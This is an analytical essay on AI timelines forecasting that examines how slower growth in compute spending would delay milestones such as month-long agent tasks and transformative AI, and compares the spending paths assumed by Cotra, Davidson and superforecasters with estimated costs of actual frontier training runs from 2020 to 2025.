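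## How far does the choice of path move projected dates?

One more year of rapid spending growth could bring transformative AI closer by a few months or by several years, depending mostly on whether algorithms would keep improving at the same pace after spending growth slowed. The effect also depends on how far away transformative AI is, because slower spending growth can't delay it if it arrives before the slowdown begins.

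### The delay formula

Suppose effective compute grows by f orders of magnitude a year before the switch point and by s orders of magnitude a year afterwards. A milestone lies G orders of magnitude beyond the level that developers have reached at the switch. Covering that distance takes G/s years at the slow rate and would have taken G/f years at the fast one. The difference is the delay:

delay in years = G × (1/s − 1/f)

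If the switch comes a year later, developers cover another f orders of magnitude at the fast rate. That takes them one year instead of the f/s years it would have taken at the slow rate, so:

years gained from one more fast year = f/s − 1

This holds as long as the milestone is at least one fast year beyond the original switch.

The next table uses the same round rates as before for spending (×2.5 a year before the switch and ×1.03 after it) and price-performance (×1.35 throughout). Only the assumption about algorithms changes from row to row.

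| Algorithmic progress | f | s | Delay per order of magnitude beyond the switch | Gain from one more fast year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ×3 a year throughout | 1.01 | 0.62 | 0.6 years | 0.6 years |
| ×3 a year, then slowing in proportion to compute | 1.01 | 0.27 | 2.7 years | 2.7 years |
| None at any time | 0.53 | 0.14 | 5.1 years | 2.7 years |
| ×3 a year, then none | 1.01 | 0.14 | 6.0 years | 6.0 years |

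An extra fast year is worth 2.7 years whether algorithms don't improve or their improvement slows in proportion to compute growth. In the second case, algorithmic progress multiplies f and s by the same factor, which cancels out of f/s.

The rate of algorithmic progress matters less than whether that progress depends on compute. If it doesn't, one more year of rapid spending growth makes the projected date 0.9 years earlier when algorithmic progress is ×2 a year and 0.4 years earlier when it is ×6, the two ends of the range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If progress is ×3 a year and half of it depends on growing compute, the extra year makes the date about 1.25 years earlier.

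The rate of spending growth after the switch also matters. If growth falls only to ×1.7 a year, roughly what the supply of chips currently allows, an extra year of fast growth brings the projected date forward by 0.2 years with independent algorithms and 0.5 years with proportional ones. Much of the disagreement about the switch point is therefore about whether spending growth falls all the way to the pace of the economy.

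The effect on a date also grows with distance. In this table, the switch comes four years from now.

| Distance of the milestone today | Years until it arrives with no switch | With a switch, algorithms still ×3 | With a switch, algorithms slowing in proportion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 orders of magnitude | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 5.6 | 7.6 |
| 8 | 8.0 | 10.4 | 18.6 |
| 12 | 11.9 | 16.9 | 33.3 |

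Forecasters who agree completely about spending can therefore differ by 15 years on the date of a distant milestone because they disagree about research. The date is especially sensitive in a forecast that leaves out algorithms, such as Epoch AI's projection of 2046 for the median biological anchor. In that forecast, each order of magnitude of compute needed after the switch to slower spending growth adds about five years.

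### Tying algorithms to compute

Whitfill and colleagues' November 2025 forecast assumes that algorithmic progress depends on compute. It projects the time horizon of AI agents, a measure developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it fits a logistic curve to each agent's success rate on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80% for a stricter version.

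The model starts with two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, A is the gain from better algorithms, and E is the compute developers use for experiments. F can be any smooth function. The second equation is standard in the economics of research. A positive β means that ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve, and λ sets how much running more experiments helps.

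Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of algorithms, which is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. This rate can stay constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. If experiments pull ahead, algorithmic progress speeds up until A catches up, and if they fall behind, it slows down. In the long run:

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Whitfill and colleagues then assume that training and experiments each keep a fixed share of R&D compute. Both therefore grow as fast as the total, which gives:

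growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute

Here ε is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same. If ε is constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon.

They infer that ε is constant because OpenAI's R&D compute and its models' time horizons both grew at roughly constant rates between 2019 and 2025. With λ/β fixed, the last equation can hold only if ε was constant too. A constant ε means that F is a power law, so each tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. They estimate ε at 0.454, which makes that factor about 2.8.

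The researchers tested this on two families of models with public weights, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within a family share nearly the same algorithms but differ in training compute, so the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. The researchers estimated most of the time horizons from scores on other benchmarks. For Llama, they also ran METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

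A single slope for all 30 data points explained most of the variation within the groups (R² = 0.906, where 1 would be a perfect fit). The trend levelled off at the high end, possibly because Meta trained all sizes of Llama on the same amount of text, which left the largest model short of data for its size. Whitfill and colleagues therefore used a published formula to replace each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same training loss, which raised R² to 0.949. The fit covers about four orders of magnitude of compute, but they don't consider it decisive because it includes only two model families and still shows some levelling off.

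The test also doesn't check the assumption that matters most for the dates, which is about how compute affects algorithms. Algorithms hardly vary within a family, so these models can show only how compute affects the time horizon. The historical trends can't be used to test the assumption either, because the time horizon would still have grown at a constant rate if algorithms had improved steadily for reasons unrelated to compute.

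The two explanations imply different effects from a slowdown. From the same data, Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improved by a factor of 3.5 a year, with a 95% interval from about 1.9 to 37. If that progress continued at the same rate after compute growth halved, growth in the time horizon would slow by about a quarter rather than by half.

### Seven years late

Whitfill and colleagues measured how fast OpenAI's time horizons had grown relative to its R&D compute. To forecast future horizons, they multiplied that ratio by projected compute growth. They derived this growth from OpenAI's own spending projection, in which spending growth slows in about 2028, and assumed FLOP per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate.

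On the old trend, agents would complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2029, but the slowdown moves that date to 2033. For 80% reliability, the slowdown delays the date by seven years.

The slowdown delays the stricter milestone more because the 80% time horizon is shorter than the 50% one, so agents have further to go when the slowdown begins and G is larger. It also delays milestones with longer tasks more, for the same reason. With a slope of 0.454, going from one-week tasks (40 hours of work) to one-month tasks (about 167 hours) takes 1.4 orders of magnitude of effective compute. At the rates in the first table, that takes 1.4 years of fast growth, 2.2 years of slow growth with independent algorithms, or 5 years of slow growth with proportional ones.

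Whitfill and colleagues also considered the possibility that the levelling off in their data is real. A more flexible curve, in which ε falls as compute rises, fits slightly better (R² = 0.972). With that curve, one-week tasks arrive seven years late instead of two. Each further increase in the time horizon needs more compute than the last, so more of the required compute growth comes after the slowdown begins. If ε rises with scale instead, the main forecast overstates the delays.

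They also tried adding human researchers to the model. They used an earlier estimate that labor counts for about two-thirds of research input at OpenAI, and assumed that its staff would keep growing 1.6× a year. Halving compute growth would then slow the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. Adding researchers makes little difference because their number grows much more slowly than compute.

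Research done by AI systems might partly offset a slowdown in compute. The model excludes a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own software so effectively that progress accelerates without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues say their forecast applies only until such a process begins. Even before then, AI agents could add a lot of research labor. If compute grew fourfold a year and effective research labor fivefold, halving compute growth would slow the time horizon's growth by about a third under their extended formula. But the agents need chips too, so a slowdown in compute might also slow the growth of this labor.

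Some evidence suggests that AI labor already matters. A METR study found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), cautions that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. A doubling would make it harder to treat labor as unimportant, but it wouldn't show that progress could continue without growing compute, because Anthropic's compute was growing rapidly at the time.

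### What newer time horizons change

Agents have improved faster than the trend that Whitfill and colleagues used. In that trend, which comes from METR's original data, the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 (METR, 2026). Newsroom America now gives a doubling time of four months, which would multiply the time horizon by 8 each year instead of about 3.3.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes how quickly her forecast of AI time horizons became outdated. In January 2026, the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, and her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By March, Cotra expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

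If a model had a time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, one-month tasks are 3.8 doublings away. Agents would reach them in spring 2028 if the horizon doubles every seven months, or in spring 2027 if it doubles every four. Both dates fall before or near the start of the slowdown in OpenAI's projection, so most of the four-year delay disappears. Even starting from 5.3 hours, the bottom of the interval, the dates would be January 2029 and October 2027.

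The faster trend also fits poorly with a model in which the time horizon grows in proportion to compute. Whitfill and colleagues found that the two had been growing at nearly the same rate. OpenAI's computing power grew fourfold in 2025, close to the earlier pace, but a time horizon growing ×8 a year would be growing about 1.5 times as fast on a logarithmic scale. Something other than the total amount of compute must have contributed, and the spread of reinforcement learning is a likely candidate. If that was a one-off gain, the time horizon and compute could return to growing at nearly the same rate.

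These measurements are less reliable than the trend lines suggest. METR warned in May 2026 that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable, and it had measured human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours. A November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but agents remain weaker at work that needs judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful.

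ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how uncertainty in human completion times affects the results. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between people would shift every time horizon by a factor of 2.3. While progress is fast, at seven months per doubling, that shift would move projected dates by about eight months. After a switch that slows everything in proportion, at the rates in the first table, it would move them by more than two and a half years.

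*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) shows a much larger gap between forecasts and data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, extrapolations from METR's measurements give time horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take about three years at the older pace, or nearly eleven if they came after a proportional slowdown. The switch point therefore matters more for forecasts of messy real-world work than for forecasts of benchmark tasks.

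A straight line may not be the right way to extend the trend. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks lasting between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best agents have moved through that easier range since 2019. The next tenfold increase in compute may therefore extend time horizons less than past growth suggests, which would lengthen the delays.

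By contrast, METR (2026) thinks the time horizon will eventually grow faster than exponentially, because an AI system that could do anything a person can would have no limit on the length of tasks it could complete. It notes that forecasts are very sensitive to exactly how this happens and that there is little data on it.

Cotra suggests that very long software projects are mostly bundles of shorter tasks, so agents that can reliably do 80 hours of work might be able to run much larger projects by dividing them up. She doubts that this will fully work, because splitting up a project well is itself a long task. To the extent that it does work, year-long projects need little more effective compute than 80-hour ones, so slower spending growth would delay AI that can do them by much less.

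### Slower inputs and a median of 2090

Cotra's biological anchors model has a much more distant target, and its spending assumptions move its results by decades. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on existential risks with 169 participants, including 80 superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests). A few questions were close enough to the inputs of Cotra's model that Hadshar could put the answers into it. About 30 superforecasters answered each one.

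| Input | Cotra | Median superforecaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Spending doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 in 2025 | 7 × 10^17 in 2024 |
| Price of computation halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Compute requirement halves every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

With the superforecasters' inputs, the median date for transformative AI moves from 2050 to about 2090. The probability that a developer can afford the necessary computation by 2050 falls from about 46% to about 20%. The most aggressive ends of the superforecasters' 90% ranges put the median at about 2065, and the most conservative ends put it after 2100.

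Hadshar found that the doubling time of spending was the largest single source of the difference, and a rough calculation supports this. The superforecasters' figures imply that the largest run will cost about $300 million in 2050. On the S-curve that fits Cotra's inputs, it would cost about $350 billion, more than a thousand times as much. The superforecasters' figures also make computation about 70 times as expensive as Cotra's do. Together, these differences put their training compute in 2050 nearly five orders of magnitude below hers. Spending accounts for about three of those orders of magnitude, and about half of the spending gap was already there at the start.

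The superforecasters expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra did, but this did little to close the gap. Hadshar also tried a slower rate for algorithms, with requirements halving every 2.7 years instead of every 1.6, and the results barely changed. This is presumably because Cotra's model leaves limited room for algorithms to improve, so it depends more on money and chips.

The shift is as large as 40 years partly because Cotra was very uncertain how much computation transformative AI requires. Her distribution covers many orders of magnitude, so the probability of transformative AI rises slowly once spending growth has slowed. With the superforecasters' inputs, it rises from 20% in 2050 to 60% in 2100, or 0.8 percentage points a year. At that pace, it takes more than 30 years to go from 20% to 50%.

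Spending alone doesn't account for the 40 years, since computing prices and the starting values also changed. The inputs weren't strictly comparable. For example, the tournament's question about chips used retail prices, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get. The tournament's question about algorithms concerned image classification, where researchers can aim directly at a well-defined benchmark. When asked directly, the superforecasters gave transformative AI only a 3.75% chance by 2070, while Cotra's model with their inputs gave about 35%, so most of their skepticism was unrelated to spending.

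The forecasters' reasoning also explains much of the difference. Many took current costs and applied a modest multiplier, while Cotra worked backwards from what a large company could afford. Some argued that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years. By 2023, the largest run had cost more than the forecasters' median forecast for the end of 2024, and Epoch AI's estimated range for GPT-4.5 in early 2025 includes the $300 million that their forecasts implied for 2050.

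### Why near milestones barely react

In the interactive version of Davidson's takeoff model, AI automates the whole economy in about 2040. A 2025 update moved that date to about 2030, mainly through two changes.

Davidson had effective compute growing about ×2.5 a year. The update raised this to about ×12, based on Epoch AI's trends for training compute and algorithms, which alone brought the date forward to late 2034. The update also assumed that AI systems from late 2024 could already automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. Davidson put the gap between 1% and 100% automation at about six orders of magnitude of compute, so this assumption lowered the requirement for full automation from 10^36 to about 2 × 10^32 FLOP. That change alone would have brought the date forward to 2032, and the two changes together brought it to late 2028.

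The 2.5% figure is a judgment based on what the systems seemed able to do, and the update acknowledges that it is hard to support with data. The figure has as much weight as all the measured trends combined.

The update then allowed for financial limits, because the current pace seemed unlikely to last beyond 2030 unless AI appeared very close to full automation. It lowered the yearly growth of training compute from ×4 to ×3.25 for the 2025 generation of models, ×3 in 2027, ×2.75 in 2028 and ×2.5 in 2030. Algorithmic progress slowed half as much. The central scenario still reaches full automation by the end of 2028. An aggressive scenario with no slowdown gives 2026, a conservative one gives 2035, and the average of the three is about 2030.

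By the end of 2028, these gradual slowdowns leave effective compute at about a quarter of what unbroken trends would give, which amounts to losing seven to nine months of progress. With Davidson's original requirement of 10^36 FLOP, the same slowdowns would delay full automation by almost three years, not counting any help from AI researchers. The lower requirement brings the milestone close enough that the spending path has little time to affect it.

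Faster investment late in the process makes even less difference. In Davidson's model, chip spending speeds up after wake-up. Raising its growth rate after that point from 19% to 40% a year brings full automation only about four months earlier in the update's central scenario. The faster rate adds 0.07 orders of magnitude of spending a year, and only about two years pass between wake-up and full automation. By then, AI systems are also speeding up research on algorithms, which contributes far more than the additional chips.

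The conservative scenario's date is seven years later than the central scenario's, but slower spending accounts for only part of that delay. The conservative scenario lets compute growth fall to ×1.5 a year by the early 2030s. It also halves the rate of algorithmic progress to ×1.5 a year and widens the gap between 1% and 100% automation from six orders of magnitude to eight, and both of these changes push the date back further.

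The AI Futures Project's model gives a cleaner comparison, because a user can stop compute growth on a chosen date without changing anything else. With one forecaster's inputs, the model projects that AI will be able to fully automate coding in early 2030. If compute for training and experiments stops growing at the start of 2027, the projected date moves to 2039. If growth stops at the start of 2029, the date moves to March 2031, only about a year later than with no stop.

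A stop two years earlier therefore delays the milestone by about eight more years, which is more than the simple formula would predict. Compared with how long it would have taken without a stop, the remaining progress takes a little under twice as long after the later stop and nearly four times as long after the earlier one. The slow rate isn't constant in this model, because research continues for a while to benefit from the compute that developers already have, and algorithmic progress slows only gradually. Progress toward a milestone just beyond the stop is therefore slowed less than progress toward a more distant one, much of which happens after these effects have faded.

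Even the later stop, which halts compute growth at the start of 2029, increases the model's projected time between fully automated coding and superintelligence from 1.3 years to about four.

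## How did spending from 2020 to 2025 compare with the assumed paths?

The most expensive known training run of 2025 was xAI's Grok 4, at about $490 million. Cotra's path had the largest run costing $1 billion that year, which was too high by a factor of two. Davidson's growth rate implied about $95 million, and the median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament expected $35 million in 2024. Both were too low by a factor of five or more.

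Nearly all of these comparisons rest on outside estimates, so it helps to know what the estimates count.

### Three ways to price a training run

The simplest method is to multiply the chip-hours by the price of renting a chip. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which rent for $1.90 to $2.20 an hour. That gives a median cost of $490 million. Rental prices include the cloud company's profit, so they can overstate the cost to a developer that owns its chips.

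The second method spreads the purchase price of the chips over their useful life, which accountants call amortization. In his January 2023 report for Epoch AI, Ben Cottier wrote the hardware part as:

hardware cost = (training time ÷ chip lifetime) × number of chips × price per chip

Electricity is an additional cost. For Grok 4, this method also gives $490 million. The run used about 310 gigawatt-hours, which would cost $25 million to $62 million at the electricity prices Epoch AI assumes, so most of the spending was on hardware.

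The third method counts the full price of the cluster, regardless of later use. xAI trained Grok 4 at its Colossus data center, which has over 200,000 chips according to Mezha's *Training the Grok 4 AI cost $490 million*. For another large data center, Epoch AI gives a capital cost of $35 billion and computing power equal to 700,000 H100s, or $50,000 per H100. At that price, Colossus would have cost about $10 billion, roughly twenty times the cost of the run. The ratio is so high because the run needed the cluster for only 51 days, assuming xAI used all 200,000 chips at once.

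The amortized figure depends on how long the chips stay useful. At $50,000 per chip, Epoch AI's result implies a lifetime of about three years. Cottier assumed two years in a 2023 report, and that lifetime would raise the cost of Grok 4 to about $740 million. The calculation is rough because part of the $50,000 pays for buildings that outlast the chips.

The first two methods agree for Grok 4, but they didn't for earlier models. Meyer (2024) reports in *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* that the cloud provider Lambda put the cost of GPT-3 at over $4.6 million. In Epoch AI's amortized estimates, AlphaGo Zero was still the most expensive model in 2020, at $1.5 million, so the estimate for GPT-3 must be lower than that. The methods therefore differ at least threefold for GPT-3. For GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues estimated an amortized cost of $40 million, while OpenAI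 gave $100 million.

OpenAI may also have been counting more than the final training run. Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models* estimates that hardware made up 47% to 67% of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4, including staff and experiments. A figure for the whole development cost would therefore be 1.5 to 2 times as high as the spending on hardware.

### The costliest run of each year

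The table lists the cost of the most expensive known training run among the models released each year. Cotra gave figures for 2020, 2021 and 2025, and the figures for 2022 to 2024 assume steady growth from $80 million at the end of 2021 to $1 billion at the end of 2025. Davidson's column starts at his figure of $10 million for 2022 and grows by a factor of 2.1 each year.

| Year | Costliest known run | Estimated cost | Method | Cotra's path | Davidson's path |
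| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | $4.6 million | Rental | $20 million | |
| 2021 | Megatron-Turing NLG | $2.1 million | Amortized | $80 million | |
| 2022 | Minerva | $3.3 million | Amortized | $150 million | $10 million |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | $40 million | Amortized | $280 million | $21 million |
| 2024 | Llama 3 | $54 million | Derived from Grok 4 | $530 million | $45 million |
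| 2025 | Grok 4 | $490 million | Both | $1 billion | $95 million |

The drop after 2020 comes from the change in method. The 2024 figure is the least reliable. It comes from Mezha's report that Grok 4 cost nine times as much as Meta's Llama 3, and GPT-4o may have cost more than Llama 3. At $2 per chip-hour and 25% utilization, Epoch AI's range for GPT-4o's training compute would cost $22 million to $112 million.

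Poleg's *The price of the frontier* provides a check on the later rows. It charts the record cost in Epoch AI's database, in 2023 dollars, and finds that it has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4. That is consistent with a rise from $40 million to between $400 million and $500 million.

Dating training runs by model release makes the spending look later than it was. Cotra aimed to forecast when a training run would finish, and OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, but Epoch AI thinks its training run probably began in May 2024 and ended that September. The midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges for that run, about 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12 per chip-hour, give a cost of about $390 million.

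| Training finished | Run | Estimated cost | Cotra's path at the end of that year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | GPT-4 | $40 million to $100 million | $150 million |
| 2024 | GPT-4.5 | $390 million | $530 million |
| 2025 | Grok 4 | $490 million | $1 billion |

Sorted this way, the record looks much closer to Cotra's path. Her early milestones were the least accurate. No known run finished in 2020 cost anywhere near $20 million, and the most expensive known run of 2021 cost less than a tenth of her $80 million, even if renting the chips would have tripled the amortized cost. She had guessed that companies were already training larger models than the ones they published. By late 2024, spending had nearly caught up with her path.

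### How far behind was the $1 billion run?

One billion dollars is 2.04 times what Grok 4 cost. Costs would grow by that factor in about 7 months at Epoch AI's current trend figure of ×3.5 a year, or in 10 months at the ×2.4 a year that Cottier and colleagues measured.

Adjusting for inflation widens the gap a little. Cotra's amounts are in 2020 dollars, and US consumer prices rose by about a quarter between 2020 and 2025, so her $1 billion is about $1.25 billion in 2025 dollars. With this adjustment, spending was 9 to 13 months behind her assumed path.

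One of these runs could have cost $1 billion or more, but this is unlikely for GPT-4.5. Multiplying Epoch AI's highest values for the three inputs to that estimate gives about $1.2 billion, but each value is a 90th percentile, and all three are unlikely to be that high together. If the inputs vary independently and follow lognormal distributions, the 80% interval is about $205 million to $750 million, and the chance that the run cost $1 billion or more is about 3%. The estimate for Grok 4 rests on public statements by xAI that Epoch AI describes as often vague. Other developers may have trained a larger model without saying so, although Anthropic's Jared Kaplan says that outsiders have typically overestimated the computation behind Anthropic's models.

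So $490 million is probably about right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives about $500 million for frontier runs. Both figures are well above Cotra's conservative figure of $300 million for 2025 and somewhat below Hadshar's best guess of $650 million.

How much a shortfall of this size matters depends on how fast spending grows after 2025. At recent growth rates, spending doubles in less than a year, so the delay is short. But on Cotra's path, growth slows in 2025, and spending then doubles only every 2 to 2.5 years. If that slowdown had arrived on time, starting at half the expected level would have put spending 2 to 2.5 years behind her path for most of the climb to the ceiling. The data up to 2025 don't show whether the error is minor or fairly serious, because they cover only the part of her path before the slowdown.

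### The forecasts that were too low

The superforecasters predicted $35 million for 2024, about a tenth of what GPT-4.5 probably cost. Their timing was unlucky, because the tournament stopped accepting changes on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. GPT-4 had already finished training by then, but nobody outside OpenAI could use that information.

Davidson's error has a similar source. He assumed the largest run in 2022 cost $10 million, but GPT-4 cost between $40 million and $100 million. His growth rate of ×2.1 a year was more accurate. From GPT-4 in August 2022 to Grok 4 in mid-2025, the cost of the record run grew by ×1.7 to ×2.4 a year, depending on what GPT-4 cost. Even with the right growth rate, a path that starts too low can be years late. Davidson expected a $4 billion run in 2030. Starting from Grok 4, the record run would reach that cost in 2030 with growth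 of ×1.6 a year, or in early 2027 with growth of ×3.5 a year.

Cottier's 2023 report shows how hidden runs can make spending growth appear to slow when it hasn't. He found that the cost of large-scale systems had grown by only ×1.6 a year since 2015, and concluded that the cost of the most expensive runs was growing significantly more slowly than that of machine learning systems in general. He noted that this was consistent with the slowdown that Cotra, and Lohn and Musser, expected in the 2020s. Extending his trend to the start of 2030 gave a cost of $80 million for a large run, with a 90% interval of $6 million to $700 million. Grok 4 cost six times the central estimate, four and a half years before that date.

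Cottier knew that two AlphaGo systems near the start of his data had used an exceptional amount of computation, which made everything later look flat. The data also left out GPT-4, because OpenAI hadn't announced it when the report came out in January 2023. GPT-4 had finished training five months earlier and cost more than ten times as much as Minerva, the most expensive system in the report at $3.27 million. Cottier's own forecast for 2025 was $380 million, far above this trend and much closer to what happened, with a wide interval from $55 million to $1.5 billion.

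### The computation arrived on time

Cotra used the spending path to estimate how much computation developers could afford, and her estimate of that computation for 2025 was almost exactly right. Her figures imply that AlphaStar's 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP cost about $1 million. She assumed that the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, so five years later a dollar would buy about 5.2 × 10^17 FLOP and $1 billion would buy 5.2 × 10^26. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train.

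xAI spent half as much as Cotra expected but got about 10^18 FLOP per dollar, twice what she expected, so the total compute matched her forecast. The match is partly luck, since either estimate could easily be off by a factor of two.

Her later correction to computing prices made this forecast worse. In her model after the 2022 changes, a dollar bought 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP in 2025, so a $1 billion run would have used almost eight times as much computation as Grok 4. To provide that much computation per dollar at $2 per chip-hour, an H100 would have had to run at about twice its peak speed for the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At half its peak speed, it would have had to rent for about 47 cents an hour. The correction allowed for large discounts and better utilization. Those allowances may have been reasonable for the previous generation of chips, but the resulting prices for 2025 were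 too low.

Epoch AI's 2022 projection of training compute looks accurate if models are dated by release, since Grok 3 passed 10^26 FLOP almost on schedule. The projection was a little too low if models are dated by when they were trained. GPT-4.5's training run, which ended in 2024, used an estimated 1.6 to 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP, based on the midpoint estimate of its chip-hours and utilization of 25% to 35%. By July 2025, Grok 4 was about 11 months ahead of the projected median, if the median for 2025 applies to the start of the year.

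### Why was the date still so late?

If Cotra was nearly right about both spending and computation, they don't explain why her median of 2050 now looks so late to many forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's February 2026 review attributes this to algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would reduce the compute requirement by a factor of about 1.3 a year, but the measured rate is a factor of about 3.

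The review compares the growth rates assumed by Cotra and Davidson with Epoch AI's measurements. It reports that effective compute actually grew ×10.7 a year, from ×3.6 for computation and ×3.0 for algorithms, whereas Cotra and Davidson expected ×3.6 for the two together. That last figure fits Cotra's inputs up to 2025, but it is too high for her later years and for Davidson:

| Growth a year | Cotra, to 2025 | Cotra, from 2025 | Davidson | Measured |
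| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spending on the largest run | ×2.2 | ×1.3 to ×1.4 | ×1.9 to ×2.1 | ×3.5 |
| FLOP per dollar | ×1.3 | ×1.3 | Slow growth | ×1.5 |
| Algorithms | ×1.2 to ×1.4 | ×1.2 to ×1.4 | ×1.2 | ×3 |
| Effective compute | ×3.5 to ×4.1 | ×2.1 to ×2.6 | About ×2.5 | About ×16 |

Cotra's ×2.2 is the average annual growth from her $20 million at the end of 2020 to $1 billion at the end of 2025, slower than the six-month doubling she described. Davidson's lower spending figure and his total come from the settings of the interactive version of his model. The measured column uses Epoch AI's November 2026 rates for spending and prices, which are higher than those the review used.

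The review's main conclusion holds up, at least for 2020 to 2025. Over five years, algorithms improve 3.7-fold at ×1.3 a year and about 240-fold at ×3, a difference of 1.8 orders of magnitude. The error in computation was close to zero. Even if the true algorithmic rate was only ×2, the low end of current estimates, the shortfall from algorithms is 0.9 orders of magnitude. Progress of 1.8 orders of magnitude takes four to five and a half years on Cotra's path after 2025.

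Cotra warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component of the model. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, whose 16-month halving time works out at ×1.7 a year. She chose a slower rate because researchers can aim directly at an image-classification benchmark, while nobody can yet directly measure progress on a transformative model. She also thought such a model might need advances on several partly separate problems, such as vision and motor control.

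That adjustment explains less than a third of the error. At ×1.7 a year, her forecast would still have been about 1.25 orders of magnitude short by 2025. The review attributes the rest to algorithms improving faster on tasks at the frontier than on matching AlexNet, which had become an easy task with most of the simple improvements already made.

Attributing the forecast's error to algorithmic progress rather than spending assumes that the two are separate. If much of the measured algorithmic gain came from techniques that work better in large runs, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues, then rapid budget growth caused part of that gain. Cotra would then have been right about how much developers would spend but wrong about how much they would get for it. The slow spending growth she assumed after 2025 would also imply slower algorithmic progress, so replacing ×1.3 with ×3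 for every later year would overstate that progress.

The review also overstates how much the faster growth rates moved the projected date of human-level AI. It reports that putting Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model brings the date forward to 2030. But in the 2025 update that made this change, the growth rates alone brought it forward only to late 2034. The rest of the shift came from a judgment about how much AI research existing systems could automate.

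A narrow range made these errors more damaging. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median. The review quotes an earlier criticism by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behavior. He thought the model was overconfident because it used fixed values for the price of computation and for algorithmic efficiency instead of distributions that change over time. A distribution for algorithmic progress that included ×3 a year would have made early dates more probable, even if the central estimate had stayed wrong.

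### Does the verdict depend on which spending is measured?

The review treats willingness to spend as capital spending, then multiplies it by FLOP per dollar and by the length of the training run to get computation. A separate factor for length makes sense only if the first factor is the size of the cluster, because the rental cost of a run already rises with its length. Cotra forecast the cost of the run. The same companies look very different under the different measures:

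| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 figure compared with $1 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest final run | $390 million | $490 million | Half |
| OpenAI's R&D compute | $5 billion | $9 billion (projected) | 9 times |
| Purchase of the cluster | About $3 billion | About $10 billion | 10 times |

The cluster figures use $50,000 per chip for GPT-4.5 and Grok 4. The R&D figure for 2024 comes from documents that OpenAI showed investors that September, so it includes a forecast for the last quarter. The documents listed $3 billion for training and a $1 billion charge for research compute, the cost of which was spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes research spending $2 billion and total R&D compute $5 billion. Assuming three years would raise the total to $6 billion. Adding $1.8 billion for serving users to the $5 billion estimate brings OpenAI's compute spending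 in 2024 to about $7 billion. Epoch AI also made the projection for 2025.

Spending on R&D compute passed $1 billion well before 2025. According to leaked accounts, OpenAI spent over $400 million on computation and data in 2022. To reach $5 billion in 2024, that spending had to grow by a factor of about 3.5 a year, so it probably crossed $1 billion during 2023.

Cotra's $1 billion was for a final run, though, and she expected a whole project to cost 2 to 10 times as much. R&D compute is therefore better compared with $2 billion to $10 billion. OpenAI's $9 billion is near the top of that range, but that sum covered many models and a good deal of general research.

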